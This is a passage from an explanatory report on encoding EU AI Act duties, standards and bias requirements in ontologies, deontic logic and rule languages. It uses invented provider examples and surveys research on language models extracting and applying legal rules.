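In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, an updated request in June 2025 moved the deadline to August, which they also missed. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief that the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) wrote shortly after the Act's adoption, had already attributed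 slow progress to difficulty in agreeing on new projects and their scope.

One standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management systems, has now been published and cited in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Parliament's timeline puts publication in October, when the Official Journal cited the standard.

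EN 18286 mainly concerns Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. The standard covers how a company governs, documents and controls the development of its AI over the life cycle. EN 18286, the only cited standard, therefore deals with organisational processes, which AIRO and VAIR cover least.

The legal effect of a standard also needs careful encoding. The European Commission's request for standards describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, so anyone who wants to record a presumption for Article 17 should first check the legal basis in the decision that cites EN 18286.

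The other standards are still in development, including drafts on logging (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, 2026) and bias. Until the Commission cites more of them, AIEduX can't rely on a harmonised standard to show that it manages Proctify's risks properly or trained it on suitable data. It can follow international standards from ISO and IEC, as many companies already do, and try to work out how much of the Act they cover.

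### From a clause to a requirement

The Trustworthy AI Requirements ontology (TAIR), also from the ADAPT Centre, is meant to help with that comparison. *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements* (Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis, 2024) describes how to break laws and standards into single requirements that cannot be split further, and how to link them. Each requirement has a named actor, activity or object.

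The work has three phases:

1. Someone goes through the document for defined terms and for clauses with "shall" or "shall not". In ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility.
2. Each requirement and each defined term becomes an entry in RDF. A requirement is linked to the terms it mentions and to whoever must carry it out. If it relies on a term that the document never defines, TAIR stores that term separately as a "lexical entry", which may match a definition in another document.
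3. The results go into a graph database that people can search with SPARQL.

The group chose SKOS, a simpler W3C language than OWL, to represent relations between terms. SKOS can express that one term is broader or narrower than another, or related to it, without making any claim about the things the terms describe.

The word "provider" shows why this caution is useful. Under the Act, a provider markets the system under its own name, whereas ISO/IEC 22989, the standard on AI terms that the group used, calls an organisation an AI provider if it offers products or services that use AI. A testing company that runs exams with Proctify could fit the ISO description while being a deployer under the Act. If an ontology declared the two classes equivalent in OWL, a reasoner would infer that the testing company is also a provider under the Act. It could not infer this from the weaker SKOS relation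 "related".

### A matched pair

Hernandez and colleagues demonstrate the links with a requirement from Article 18 of the draft Act. In the Commission's 2021 proposal, that article obliged providers to draw up technical documentation in line with Annex IV. For the comparison, they used ISO's common template for management system standards, which ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems also follows. Clause 7.5 of the template, on "documented information", is a plausible counterpart to Article 18.

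| | Draft AI Act, Article 18 | ISO template, clause 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Provider of a high-risk system | The organisation |
| Strictness | Shall | Shall |
| Activity | Draw up | Include in the management system |
| Object | Technical documentation with the contents of Annex IV | Documents that the standard requires or the organisation considers necessary |

In TAIR's terms, the pair looks roughly like this. The relation "ex:partlyMatches" is shorthand for the link between the two requirements.

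```
ex:DrawUpDocumentation  rdf:type            tair:Requirement .
ex:DrawUpDocumentation  tair:implementedBy  ex:Provider .
ex:DrawUpDocumentation  tair:uses           ex:TechnicalDocumentation .

ex:KeepDocumentedInfo   rdf:type            tair:Requirement .
ex:KeepDocumentedInfo   tair:implementedBy  ex:Organisation .
ex:KeepDocumentedInfo   tair:uses           ex:DocumentedInformation .

ex:KeepDocumentedInfo   ex:partlyMatches    ex:DrawUpDocumentation .
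```

The two clauses are equally strict, and their actors match well enough because a provider is normally an organisation, but their objects differ. Annex IV prescribes nine points about a particular AI system, whereas an organisation largely decides what its management system has to document. AIEduX could satisfy the ISO clause with a risk policy, training records and audit reports, none of which describe how Proctify works. The match is therefore partial, and a useful entry would also record that the contents of Annex IV are missing.

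The example is also out of date. Article 18 of the adopted Act requires providers to keep the documentation for ten years, so a link that stored only the article's number would now point to a different duty.

### What the mapping found

Hernandez and colleagues extracted 118 requirements from the draft Act's rules for providers and linked them to 46 terms that the draft defined. They stored another 23 terms as lexical entries, including "residual risk", "testing procedures" and "human oversight". These undefined terms are the clearest gaps the project found. If nothing defines "testing procedures", two providers can claim to have followed them and mean different things. The list also included "risk", which the final Act defines.

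The figures depend on many small decisions, such as whether a list of steps introduced by a single "shall" counts as one requirement or several. The published list of lexical entries includes "placing on the market" and "putting into service", although the group also lists both as terms defined in the draft. The extraction covered Articles 8 to 23 except Article 14, on human oversight.

The group wanted to find out whether conforming to the standards is enough to comply with the law. The question remains open because the group did not publish how many of the 118 requirements have a counterpart in an ISO document, or which have none. The only test it reports is a scan with OOPS!, the tool also used to check AIRO. The scan found minor design problems but can't detect a wrong match. *Ontology-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements from Regulations and Standards* (Hernandez, Golpayegani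 and Lewis, 2024), a shorter conference version, reports the same counts and test.

Outsiders would have trouble checking the matches because ISO sells its standards. The open version of the ontology on the website for ADAPT Centre's *The Trustworthy AI Requirements (TAIR)* omits descriptions of requirements from copyrighted documents. A reader can see that a clause of the Act is linked to an ISO clause but must buy the standard to judge whether the link is right. Hernandez and colleagues think the approach can reach its full potential only if the Commission and the standards bodies agree to make harmonised standards free.

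Access to the drafting process is also limited. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that the public could not see who was writing the AI standards or read the minutes. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission and accepted that it reviews the standards' substance before approving them. But she suggested ways the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

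### ISO/IEC 42001 and quality management

TAIR's forerunner compared documents more broadly. Lewis and Pandit proposed this small ontology in *An Ontology for Standardising Trustworthy AI* to find overlaps and gaps between AI standards. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis then used it to compare a draft of ISO/IEC 42001 with the draft Act and the EU's earlier checklist for trustworthy AI.

Companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 want to know how much more they must do to comply with Article 17. The Commission decided that the standard's goals and definitions do not fit the quality management system that the Act requires, and asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286. Article 17 requires, among other things, a strategy for complying with the Act itself, including its conformity assessment procedures, and a standard written for organisations worldwide would not need to include one.

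In the draft of EN 18286, "quality" means compliance with the obligations of the AI Act, according to Adam Leon Smith's article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. In ordinary quality management, it is closer to meeting the customer's requirements, which a proctoring tool could do for a university while violating its students' rights.

A company's work on ISO/IEC 42001 is still useful. According to Smith, the draft contained notes for its users and annexes that map its structure to ISO/IEC 42001 and to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. The drafters made these mappings by hand, using their own knowledge, and so did much of what TAIR proposes. A machine-readable version would mainly help companies that want to attach their own records to the clauses or also have to compare other frameworks. Hernandez and colleagues mention companies' in-house rules and the comparison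 tables of the US standards institute NIST, which are less detailed than TAIR.

### ISO/IEC 5259 and data quality

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the intended purpose. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning, including ways to measure several of these properties. Aiyankovil, Hernandez and Lewis compared the two sets of requirements using semantic methods in *Mapping Data Governance Requirements Between the European Union's AI Act and ISO/IEC 5259*.

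Aiyankovil and Lewis note in *Harmonizing AI Data Governance* that mapping the Act to standards line by line is hard because the two came from different consensus processes. One article may correspond to parts of many clauses, each of which covers it only under certain conditions that a plain triple cannot record.

Aiyankovil and Lewis therefore propose a relation called "qualifiedCompliance", which connects a compliance activity with a legal obligation. They base it on PROV-O, W3C's vocabulary for recording where things come from and who did what to them. In PROV-O, a "qualified" relation turns the link itself into an entry with its own properties. For a check that AIEduX made of its training faces, this could look as follows, with all names other than the relation's invented:

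```
ex:FaceDataCheck  ex:qualifiedCompliance  ex:Link1 .
ex:Link1          ex:obligation           ex:Article10-3 .
ex:Link1          ex:method               ex:ISO5259-Representativeness .
ex:Link1          ex:coverage             ex:Partial .
ex:Link1          ex:assessedBy           ex:DataQualityLead .
```

An auditor can now see which method AIEduX used, who thought it relevant to Article 10, and that this person considered the coverage partial, which a bare "complies with" would not show.

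The provider may still have chosen the wrong method. Suppose 4% of the students who will use Proctify have darker skin, and so do 200 of the 5,000 people in the training data. The proportions match, but 200 faces may be too few for the model to learn to judge these students reliably. The JRC argues that data measures under the Act should be tailored to the risks the provider has identified, and that standards should define what evidence a provider needs to justify its choice of metrics. A link to a general data-quality measure doesn't show that the measure fits those risks or that the provider has justified choosing it.

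### The organisation's objectives and people's rights

The JRC objects that ISO's definition of risk puts the organisation before the people affected, and the same objection applies generally to existing international AI standards. These standards also focus on how an organisation works, whereas the Act regulates a product from the first idea to its use by customers.

A match can therefore mislead even where the wording agrees. The ISO template requires an organisation to determine the risks it needs to address so that its management system achieves the intended results, whereas Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Both duties become "the organisation identifies risks" when they are reduced to actor, activity and object. AIEduX might leave false accusations off its list of risks, reasoning that an accused student will complain to the university and that its own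 business will hardly be affected. That omission could be defensible under the ISO clause, but it is serious under Article 9.

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires the organisation to assess how an AI system could affect individuals and society, and to consider the result when it assesses its risks. A mapping should link Article 9 to that requirement as well. This brings the consequences for people into the process, though the organisation still weighs them as part of pursuing its own objectives.

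The JRC finds the mismatch much worse in some areas than in others:

| Area | The JRC's view of ISO and IEC work |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Very different objectives and definitions of risk |
| Data | Several aspects missing, such as measures tailored to the identified risks |
| Transparency | A possible foundation, if a planned taxonomy covers risks to people and society |
| Robustness | Some techniques covered for certain types of system |
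| Cybersecurity | Some existing controls applicable |

This makes sense, since a log entry or an encrypted connection works in much the same way whoever it benefits. A cybersecurity mapping could probably reuse many ISO clauses, but for risk management a person needs to check whom each matched clause protects. TAIR has no field for recording this. Adding one would be easy, and users could then query for every requirement of the Act whose only matching clause protects the organisation.

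TAIR can better handle differences in strictness. ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management for AI, contains only guidance, and the JRC points out that such a document cannot give a presumption of conformity. A company can follow it and still skip a recommended step, so a link from a "shall" in Article 9 to a "should" in ISO/IEC 23894 is at best partial. Software can find these partial links if the data record whether each provision uses "shall" or "should".

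### What a mapping can prove

The conditions for a presumption fit into a formula:

$$\text{Presumed}(p, r) = \exists s\,\big(\text{Cited}(s) \wedge \text{Covers}(s, r) \wedge \text{Conforms}(p, s)\big)$$

The law presumes that a product meets a requirement if the product conforms to a standard that covers the requirement and is cited in the Official Journal. Software can look up the citation, and a cited standard's annex states which requirements it covers. Establishing conformity requires assessing the actual product, and a mapping from requirements to standards contributes nothing to that assessment.

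A mapping such as TAIR's gives only an opinion on whether a standard covers a requirement. ISO/IEC 42001 does not meet the first condition, so even a perfect match between its clauses and the Act gives no presumption of conformity. The match can still save work, because it shows which existing procedures a provider might reuse and which of the Act's requirements the provider has not yet considered. If a requirement has no match, either the standard has a gap or nobody has entered the link, and someone has to read both texts to find out which.

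Harmonised standards won't remove the need for judgement either. The JRC expects that they often cannot prescribe accuracy thresholds or oversight measures for every system, and should instead set criteria for choosing them. Hernandez and colleagues give the example of speech recognition that misunderstands certain accents. The acceptable level of error may differ between ambulance dispatch and the assessment of primary school pupils, although the same general standard applies to both. A mapping can direct both providers to the same clause, but each would still have to justify its own threshold.

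The formula also allows for a provider that follows no standard. If AIEduX's records list only EN 18286, software can correctly report that no presumption covers Proctify's training data. The software should not report a breach of Article 10, because AIEduX may have met the requirement by other means.

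## Can the legal duties themselves be written as rules?

Even if AIEduX recorded every fact about Proctify in AIRO, the file wouldn't show what the company has to do next. The SHACL rules for Annex III only label a system as high-risk. To get from that label to the duties, an encoding needs a way to express that someone must, may or must not do something.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

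Deontic logic, the logic of duties, does this by putting an operator in front of an action. $O\,a$ means that action $a$ is obligatory. Prohibition ($F$) and permission ($P$) follow from it:

$$F\,a = O\,\neg a \qquad\qquad P\,a = \neg O\,\neg a$$

An action is forbidden if there is a duty not to do it, and permitted if there is no such duty. According to *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025), "shall" in the Act usually marks an obligation, "shall not" a prohibition, and "may" or "is empowered to" a permission.

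A breach is then any case where $O\,a$ is true and $a$ is false, which software can search for. Without the operator, "every provider registers its system" would just be false as soon as one provider failed to register.

Consider the duty to register a high-risk system under Annex III, which has five parts:

| Part | In the Act | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The provider | Who provides the system |
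| Condition | The system is high-risk under Annex III | Its classification |
| Action | Register in the EU database | The entry |
| Deadline | Before selling the system or putting it into service | Two dates |
| Exception | Systems for critical infrastructure go into a national register | The area of use |

Leaving the deadline aside for a moment, a programmer could write the duty like this:

```
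r1:  provider(P,S), annexIII(S)                     =>  must(P, registerEU(S))
r2:  provider(P,S), annexIII(S), infrastructure(S)  =>  not must(P, registerEU(S))
r3:  provider(P,S), annexIII(S), infrastructure(S)  =>  must(P, registerNational(S))

r2 > r1
```

Rule r1 alone would require every Annex III system to be registered in the EU database. The last line gives r2 priority, so a system that controls a city's water supply goes into the national register instead. Logicians call a rule like r1 defeasible because a higher-priority rule can override it.

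OWL can't do this, because a new fact in OWL can add conclusions but never remove one. Here, the fact that the controller runs a water supply removes the duty to use the EU database. The drawback of rules that let a fact remove a duty is that a missing fact can lead to a wrong conclusion. If nobody recorded that the controller runs a water supply, the rules will imply that the controller's provider must enter it in the EU database, which is largely public.

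The deadline requires a comparison of dates:

$$\text{Breach}(p,s) = O_p\,\text{register}(s) \,\wedge\, \exists t\,\big(\text{sold}(s,t) \wedge \neg\exists t' < t\;\text{registered}(s,t')\big)$$

Provider $p$ is in breach if it had to register system $s$ and sold it at a time $t$ without having registered it earlier. If AIEduX registers Proctify a week after the first sale, it is correctly classed as in breach, but the formula doesn't specify whether AIEduX still had to register during that week. It presumably did, so the encoding needs a further rule that the duty continues after its deadline.

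### From British nationality to data protection

The idea of running a statute as a program is forty years old. In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. Under one of its rules, a person is a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the law took effect and a parent was a citizen or settled there.

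This rule determines a status and imposes no duty, so it needs no deontic operator, but it does need exceptions. The nationality law presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the country meets the conditions "unless the contrary is shown", so later evidence about the parents can overturn the conclusion. For vague conditions such as good character, the program relied on the user's answer.

Later projects added duties. LegalRuleML is an XML format for exchanging legal rules between programs, including obligations, permissions, exceptions and the periods in which a rule is valid. For the GDPR, the PrOnto ontology supplies the legal concepts, and the DAPRECO project added if-then rules in LegalRuleML that use those concepts. *DAOnt* (Leyva-Sánchez, Linde et al., 2025) notes that few people use LegalRuleML outside specialised reasoning systems.

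Leyva-Sánchez and colleagues chose lighter tools for the EU Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products. They encoded one obligation, one exception and one prohibition, and tested them on six invented contracts. In one, Charlie asks for the data from his smartwatch and the manufacturer never provides it. A SPARQL query can find this breach by looking for a request without a matching delivery. But the same query would report a breach even one minute after Charlie's request, although the Data Act only requires delivery "without undue delay".

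### Duties that begin with a breach

Some duties arise only after someone has breached another duty. A high-risk system must comply with the AI Act from the start, but if its provider considers it non-compliant, or has reason to, Article 20 requires the provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate".

Such duties cause problems in standard deontic logic. Lawniczak and Benzmüller encoded a version in which the provider must inform the authority. Let $c$ mean that the system complies, and let $r$ mean that the provider reports non-compliance.

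1. $O\,c$: the system must comply.
2. $\neg c \rightarrow O\,r$: if it doesn't comply, the provider must report this.
3. $O\,(c \rightarrow \neg r)$: it must be the case that a provider with a compliant system doesn't report it as non-compliant.
4. $\neg c$: the system doesn't comply.

Statements 1 and 3 together imply $O\,\neg r$, a duty not to report, while statements 2 and 4 together imply $O\,r$, a duty to report. Standard deontic logic doesn't allow both, so the four statements contradict each other and any conclusion follows from them.

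Statement 3 isn't in the Act. Lawniczak and Benzmüller added it because reporting a breach that hasn't happened would make no sense. They likewise assumed that the provider of a compliant system must not take corrective action, but acknowledged that "need not" may be the better reading. It surely is, since a company may improve a product that already complies. Replacing "must not" with "need not" removes the contradiction.

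Dyadic deontic logic avoids the contradiction where it does arise. In this logic, the second duty becomes $O(r \mid \neg c)$, meaning that reporting is obligatory given that the system doesn't comply. This separates what would be ideal from what is required now. Lawniczak and Benzmüller tested this in Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs. Isabelle proved that the provider must report and found the rules consistent. They also tested whether the rules implied an absurd duty, that the provider must kill everyone, as contradictory rules would have.

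Assigning a duty to a particular actor was harder. The software couldn't find an example confirming that the encoding of one established logic of action was consistent. Lawniczak and Benzmüller then tried two simpler extensions of dyadic logic. The more flexible one could express duties for particular groups of actors but didn't handle duties that follow a breach well. They haven't yet tested deadlines, exceptions, vague terms or beliefs. Beliefs matter for Article 20 because the duty depends on what the provider thinks or has reason to think. Software could count the complaints about Proctify, but someone would have to decide how many give the provider such a reason.

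A proof also can't reveal that a rule misstates the law, because Isabelle only checks what follows from the rules as encoded. Lawniczak and Benzmüller's encoding of the ban on social scoring applies only to systems used by or for public authorities. That condition comes from the Commission's 2021 proposal and isn't in the adopted text, which they print alongside the code. A private landlord who scored tenants would escape this version of the ban. The chatbot that tricks its user into transferring money would escape the encoded ban on manipulation, which requires a subliminal technique and counts only physical and psychological harm.

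### Use policies in AIUP

Golpayegani takes a more modest approach in AIUP, a vocabulary for policies that encode the provider's conditions for using an AI system rather than the Act's duties. AIUP is a profile, or specialised extension, of the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C standard with ready-made terms for permissions, prohibitions and duties.

In plain ODRL, a policy for Proctify could look like this:

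```
ex:ProctifyOffer
    rdf:type         odrl:Offer ;
    odrl:assigner    ex:AIEduX ;
    odrl:permission  [
        odrl:target      ex:Proctify ;
        odrl:action      odrl:use ;
        odrl:constraint  [ odrl:leftOperand   odrl:purpose ;
                           odrl:operator      odrl:isA ;
                           odrl:rightOperand  ex:ExamSupervision ] ] ;
    odrl:prohibition [
        odrl:target      ex:Proctify ;
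        odrl:action      odrl:use ;
        odrl:constraint  [ odrl:leftOperand   odrl:purpose ;
                           odrl:operator      odrl:isA ;
                           odrl:rightOperand  ex:StaffMonitoring ] ] .
```

AIEduX permits the use of Proctify for supervising exams and excludes its use for monitoring staff. If a university describes its plans in the same terms, software can compare them with the policy:

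| Planned use | Permission matches | Prohibition matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising students' online exams | Yes | No | Intended |
| Watching employees who work from home | No | Yes | Excluded |
| Measuring students' attention in lectures | No | No | Not covered |
| Supervising a safety exam for employees | Yes | Yes | Conflict |

The software needs a default for uses that the policy doesn't cover. Rejecting them is safer, because the Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. ODRL lets whoever writes a policy choose whether permissions or prohibitions prevail when they conflict. If they don't choose, a conflict makes the whole policy void, which would leave the university without permission even for its ordinary exams.

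A match shows only that the provider intended the use, and AIEduX can't make an unlawful use lawful by permitting it. An excluded use can still have legal consequences, because under Article 25 a deployer that gives a system a new purpose and thereby makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Warning the university before it does this would be valuable and requires no deontic logic.

### Models that cover several laws

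Companies rarely have to comply with only one law. Goncalves and Correia (2026), in *Operationally Audit-Ready Dual-Flow Compliance Pipelines for Conformance Matrices*, propose a common structure for the GDPR and the AI Act, with terms from DPV and AIRO. It links each legal requirement to evidence in several steps:

$$\text{requirement} \rightarrow \text{objective} \rightarrow \text{control} \rightarrow \text{evidence needed} \rightarrow \text{evidence found} \rightarrow \text{decision}$$

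For risk management under the AI Act, the control is a risk assessment, and the evidence includes an entry in a risk register and the outcome of a review. A "gate" checks this evidence before the company puts a new model into production, and marks each control as pass, fail or incomplete.

Each piece of evidence is tied to a particular development run, such as one round of training. If AIEduX retrains Proctify, the gate can therefore block the release until someone repeats the bias test. A query over dated test results would only list the old test as out of date.

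Goncalves and Correia don't claim that a complete matrix proves legal compliance. A person still has to decide that a risk register is the right control for Article 9, and if that decision is wrong, the evidence will document the wrong control. They tested the design by checking whether it could answer five kinds of audit question about an illustrative system. They report no trial in a company and no measurement of the time it saves.

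Another difficulty is that the same product can come under different laws for different customers. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In *Automated regulatory compliance for AI systems in the security domain*, Sabaliauskaite, Paskauskas and colleagues (2026) therefore sort each duty by civilian or defence use, phase of the system's life and type of requirement. Their model also covers the GDPR and NATO policies, and SPARQL queries select the duties that apply to a given deployment. They applied it to an AI system for detecting espionage. One of four peer reviewers approved the article, and the other three approved it with reservations.

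The word "exclusively" needs care in such a model. If a firm sells its espionage detector to both an army and a bank, the AI Act still applies to the product. A query that treated "defence" and "civilian" as mutually exclusive categories could miss duties that the firm has because it sells to the bank.

### Language models that write the rules

Writing all these rules by hand would take a long time. Galli, Dal Pont and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching the AI Act... with AI*, used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to extract 729 obligations from the Act. Of these, 603 are prescriptive, including 136 that fall on the European Commission, which a provider can ignore. *Lost in EU Regulation?* (2025) extends this kind of extraction to the GDPR and the Digital Services Act.

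The model had to separate real duties from other uses of "shall". For example, the sentence that the Act's advisory Board "shall be composed of one representative per Member State" defines the Board but imposes no duty on anyone. Five researchers checked a sample of the results and found that 93% of the statements the model had kept were real obligations, and that it correctly identified the type of duty, the person bound by it and the required action in over 99% of cases. These figures don't measure how many obligations the model missed.

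Galli and colleagues left out deadlines and logical connectors such as "and" and "or" because these are particularly hard to extract. The result is a searchable index of duties, but software couldn't yet run it as a set of rules, since the registration duty depends on a deadline and Article 20 depends on an "or".

Goyal, Kamath and Sunder (2026), in *Automating AI Risk Profiling with LLM-Engineered OWL Axioms and Reasoning*, went as far as producing executable rules, though from an easier text. Their employer, Siemens, assesses AI projects with 33 yes-or-no questions and 63 rules. One rule, for example, flags a risk of hallucination if a system has an AI model and produces text, audio, images or video. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, translate rules into OWL using AIRO and an internal Siemens ontology, and then used a reasoner to check the results.

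Every rule needed at least one correction. In one version, the reasoner concluded that an HR chatbot with a hallucination risk was itself a kind of hazard. Another error was harder to notice because it produced no contradiction. Claude described an output with the general term "modality" where the rule required "text", so the rule did not apply. People found this error only because they had decided in advance which hazards a test system should trigger.

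After the corrections, Goyal and colleagues ran 50 rules on two systems. The HR chatbot triggered 42 hazards and a voice assistant triggered 11. For 15 representative rules, the results matched the experts' assessment exactly. However, two systems are a small sample, and one was designed to trigger as many rules as possible. The rules were also already in if-then form, so Claude didn't have to interpret the Act. *Integrating large language models and knowledge graphs for adaptive design review* (Alnuzha and Bloch, 2026) reports a similar gap between easy and hard rules in construction. The model produced working rules in 70% of 20 trials. It succeeded 100% of the time on checks of simple parameters, but only 20–60% of the time on rules about spatial relations.

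### Language models that apply them

A language model can also use an encoding to help answer legal questions. Goyal and colleagues describe an early example, CO2 (Turaga et al., 2025), which combines a language model with a risk ontology and a graph database to extract compliance information from regulatory documents.

Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026), in *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, measured how much such a combination helps. Each of five language models turned three documents into a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts like the triples in RDF. The documents were the AI Act, a risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST and a list of security risks from the OWASP Foundation. The models then answered 42 questions, five times each, under three conditions: without any documents, with a graph limited to categories from AIRO,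 and with a graph whose categories the model had chosen itself. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5:

| Model | No documents | AIRO graph | Free graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 4.38 | 4.56 | 4.68 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 3.90 | 4.19 | 4.23 |
| gpt-oss:20b | 3.79 | 4.25 | 4.34 |
| nemotron:30b | 4.29 | 4.49 | 4.45 |
| granite4:micro | 3.29 | 3.56 | 3.48 |

All five models improved with a graph, mostly on questions that ask for a definition or a detail. Four of them had little room to improve on the eight questions about whether a piece of code complied with a clause, because they already scored between 4.6 and 5.0 without any documents.

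The experiment doesn't show that the graph caused the gains. When the models received a graph, they also received the passages its facts came from, while in the baseline they received neither. The passages alone might have helped just as much. AIRO's categories also had no clear advantage over improvised ones, which is unsurprising given that AIRO describes systems and risks. About half of the entries in the AIRO graphs fell into a single category, risk controls.

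Several kinds of error remained:

- Lists. The graphs often summarised the categories of Annex III in one description, and the models then left some out.
- Different words for related problems. Asked for the requirements on unbiased training data in all three documents, gpt-5-mini missed the OWASP entry when it used the AIRO graph, because that entry is about "poisoning".
- Searching. The smaller models made poor use of the graph tools and often found almost no evidence.
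- Wrong provisions. Baldwin and Ghanavati praise an answer to "What is a high-risk AI system?" for quoting Article 6(3), but that paragraph mainly contains the exemptions.

*GraphCompliance* (Chung, Ko et al., 2025) is a better test of the graph itself, because it compares the method with other ways of retrieving text. On 300 GDPR scenarios, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 4.1 to 7.2 points higher than theirs. Ordinary graph software follows cross-references and chains of exceptions, and the language model assesses only what is left. This division of labour is sensible, because whether one rule overrides another should never depend on a language model's interpretation of a sentence.

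None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so their scores are little guide to what the best models can do now. Newer tests focus on the AI Act. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can assess a system's compliance. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) describes a question-and-answer challenge organised by regenold. The baseline models had to answer in a few sentences and cite articles in a fixed format, which makes the citations easy to check automatically. But a model can cite Article 27 correctly and still be wrong about whether a particular bank must do an impact assessment.

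### Which duties software can check

Much depends on how the Act words a duty. Galli and colleagues contrast a duty to maintain a record with a duty to take "appropriate" safety measures. Both require action, but only the record is specific enough for software to look for. Many of the Act's duties contain some of each:

| Duty | What software can check | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Register an Annex III system | Whether an entry exists and predates the first sale | Whether the system is high-risk |
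| Keep the technical documentation for ten years | Whether the file still exists | Little |
| Keep logs for an appropriate period of at least six months | Whether anyone deleted them earlier | Whether six months is enough |
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a non-compliant system | Whether the provider did one of these, and when | When it had reason to act, and which step was appropriate |
| Use sufficiently representative data | The share of each group in the data | What share is sufficient |
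| Reach an appropriate level of accuracy | The measured accuracy | What level is appropriate |

Duties to inform someone are probably among the easiest to check, because a message leaves a dated record. Galli and colleagues count 88 such duties. But even a precise duty can have a vague condition. The registration rule, for example, can be applied only after someone has decided whether the system is high-risk.

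Lawniczak and Benzmüller suggest handling vague terms with fuzzy logic, which gives a statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A measure could then be "necessary" to degree 0.7, but someone still has to choose the 0.7 and decide whether it is enough. It is more honest to leave a vague term as a question in the program for a person to answer, and to record who answered it and why. Lawniczak and Benzmüller also count "at a minimum" as vague, but this phrase sets a lower limit, which software can check easily. Equality law relies on vague terms even more heavily.

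The alternative is to replace a vague duty with specific checks. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) sort the duties for high-risk systems into eleven requirements and break each into verification activities. They distinguish controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, from tests, which measure how the system behaves. They draw the activities from standards, audit manuals and research, and illustrate the method with a system from the car industry.

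For robustness, they list two controls and five tests, including stress testing and deliberate attacks on the system. For human oversight, all seven activities are controls, such as confirming that an operator can override the system and that its actions are logged. Some of the seven go beyond Article 14, which doesn't require user consent or an opt-out. A company that turned the whole list into rules would therefore impose duties on itself that the Act doesn't contain.

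Buscemi and colleagues also list no test of whether people use the override. One possible test is to give a recruiter some plainly wrong rankings and count how many she corrects.

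## What can be recorded and checked about bias?

The AI Act requires providers to look for bias and respond to what they find, but it doesn't define "bias", name a metric for it, or set a limit on how differently a system may treat two groups. Software can check much of the providers' work on bias, but only after someone has decided which differences count.

### Biased data and feedback loops

Under the amended duties in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the provider of a high-risk system must examine its training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. It must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, and must suit the place and setting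 of use. For example, a provider that trained a hiring tool on German CVs may need more data before selling it in Portugal.

A simple shape for these duties can easily be too strict. The Act lets a provider meet the criteria with a combination of data sets, so a shape that tests Acme's German and Portuguese sets separately could report two failures even if the two sets together meet them. For a system that involves no training, the duties cover only the testing data, so a shape that requires a record of training data would wrongly reject such a system.

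Representative data can still be biased. A recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that bias can be inherent in data sets, especially historical ones. Suppose women make up 40% of the applicants in Acme's data, the same share as in real life, but the managers who made past hiring decisions preferred men. The data will pass a check of proportions, and CVRanker will learn the managers' preference. Article 10 also requires providers to formulate their assumptions about what the data measure. Here the assumption would be that "hired" means "qualified", and a reviewer can dispute it once Acme has written it down.

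Bias can also grow after a system is sold. Article 15, reproduced in RGPD's *Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity*, requires providers of systems that continue to learn on the market to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* also uses a hiring assistant to explain these feedback loops. If CVRanker shortlists few people from one group, employers will hire few of them. If the tool then learns from who was hired, it will have even fewer successful examples from that group.

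Software can trace such a loop if the data include a record of their origin. Acme could use PROV-O, the W3C vocabulary for provenance, to link each batch of training data to the version of CVRanker that produced the shortlists it came from. A query could then list every batch the tool has influenced. To find out how much bias a batch reintroduced, Acme would also need to know how some of the applicants the tool ranked low would have performed.

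### Sensitive data under Article 4a

To compare groups, a provider has to know who belongs to each one. The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, these include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list. Acme can therefore compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules, but it needs a specific exception to compare ethnic groups.

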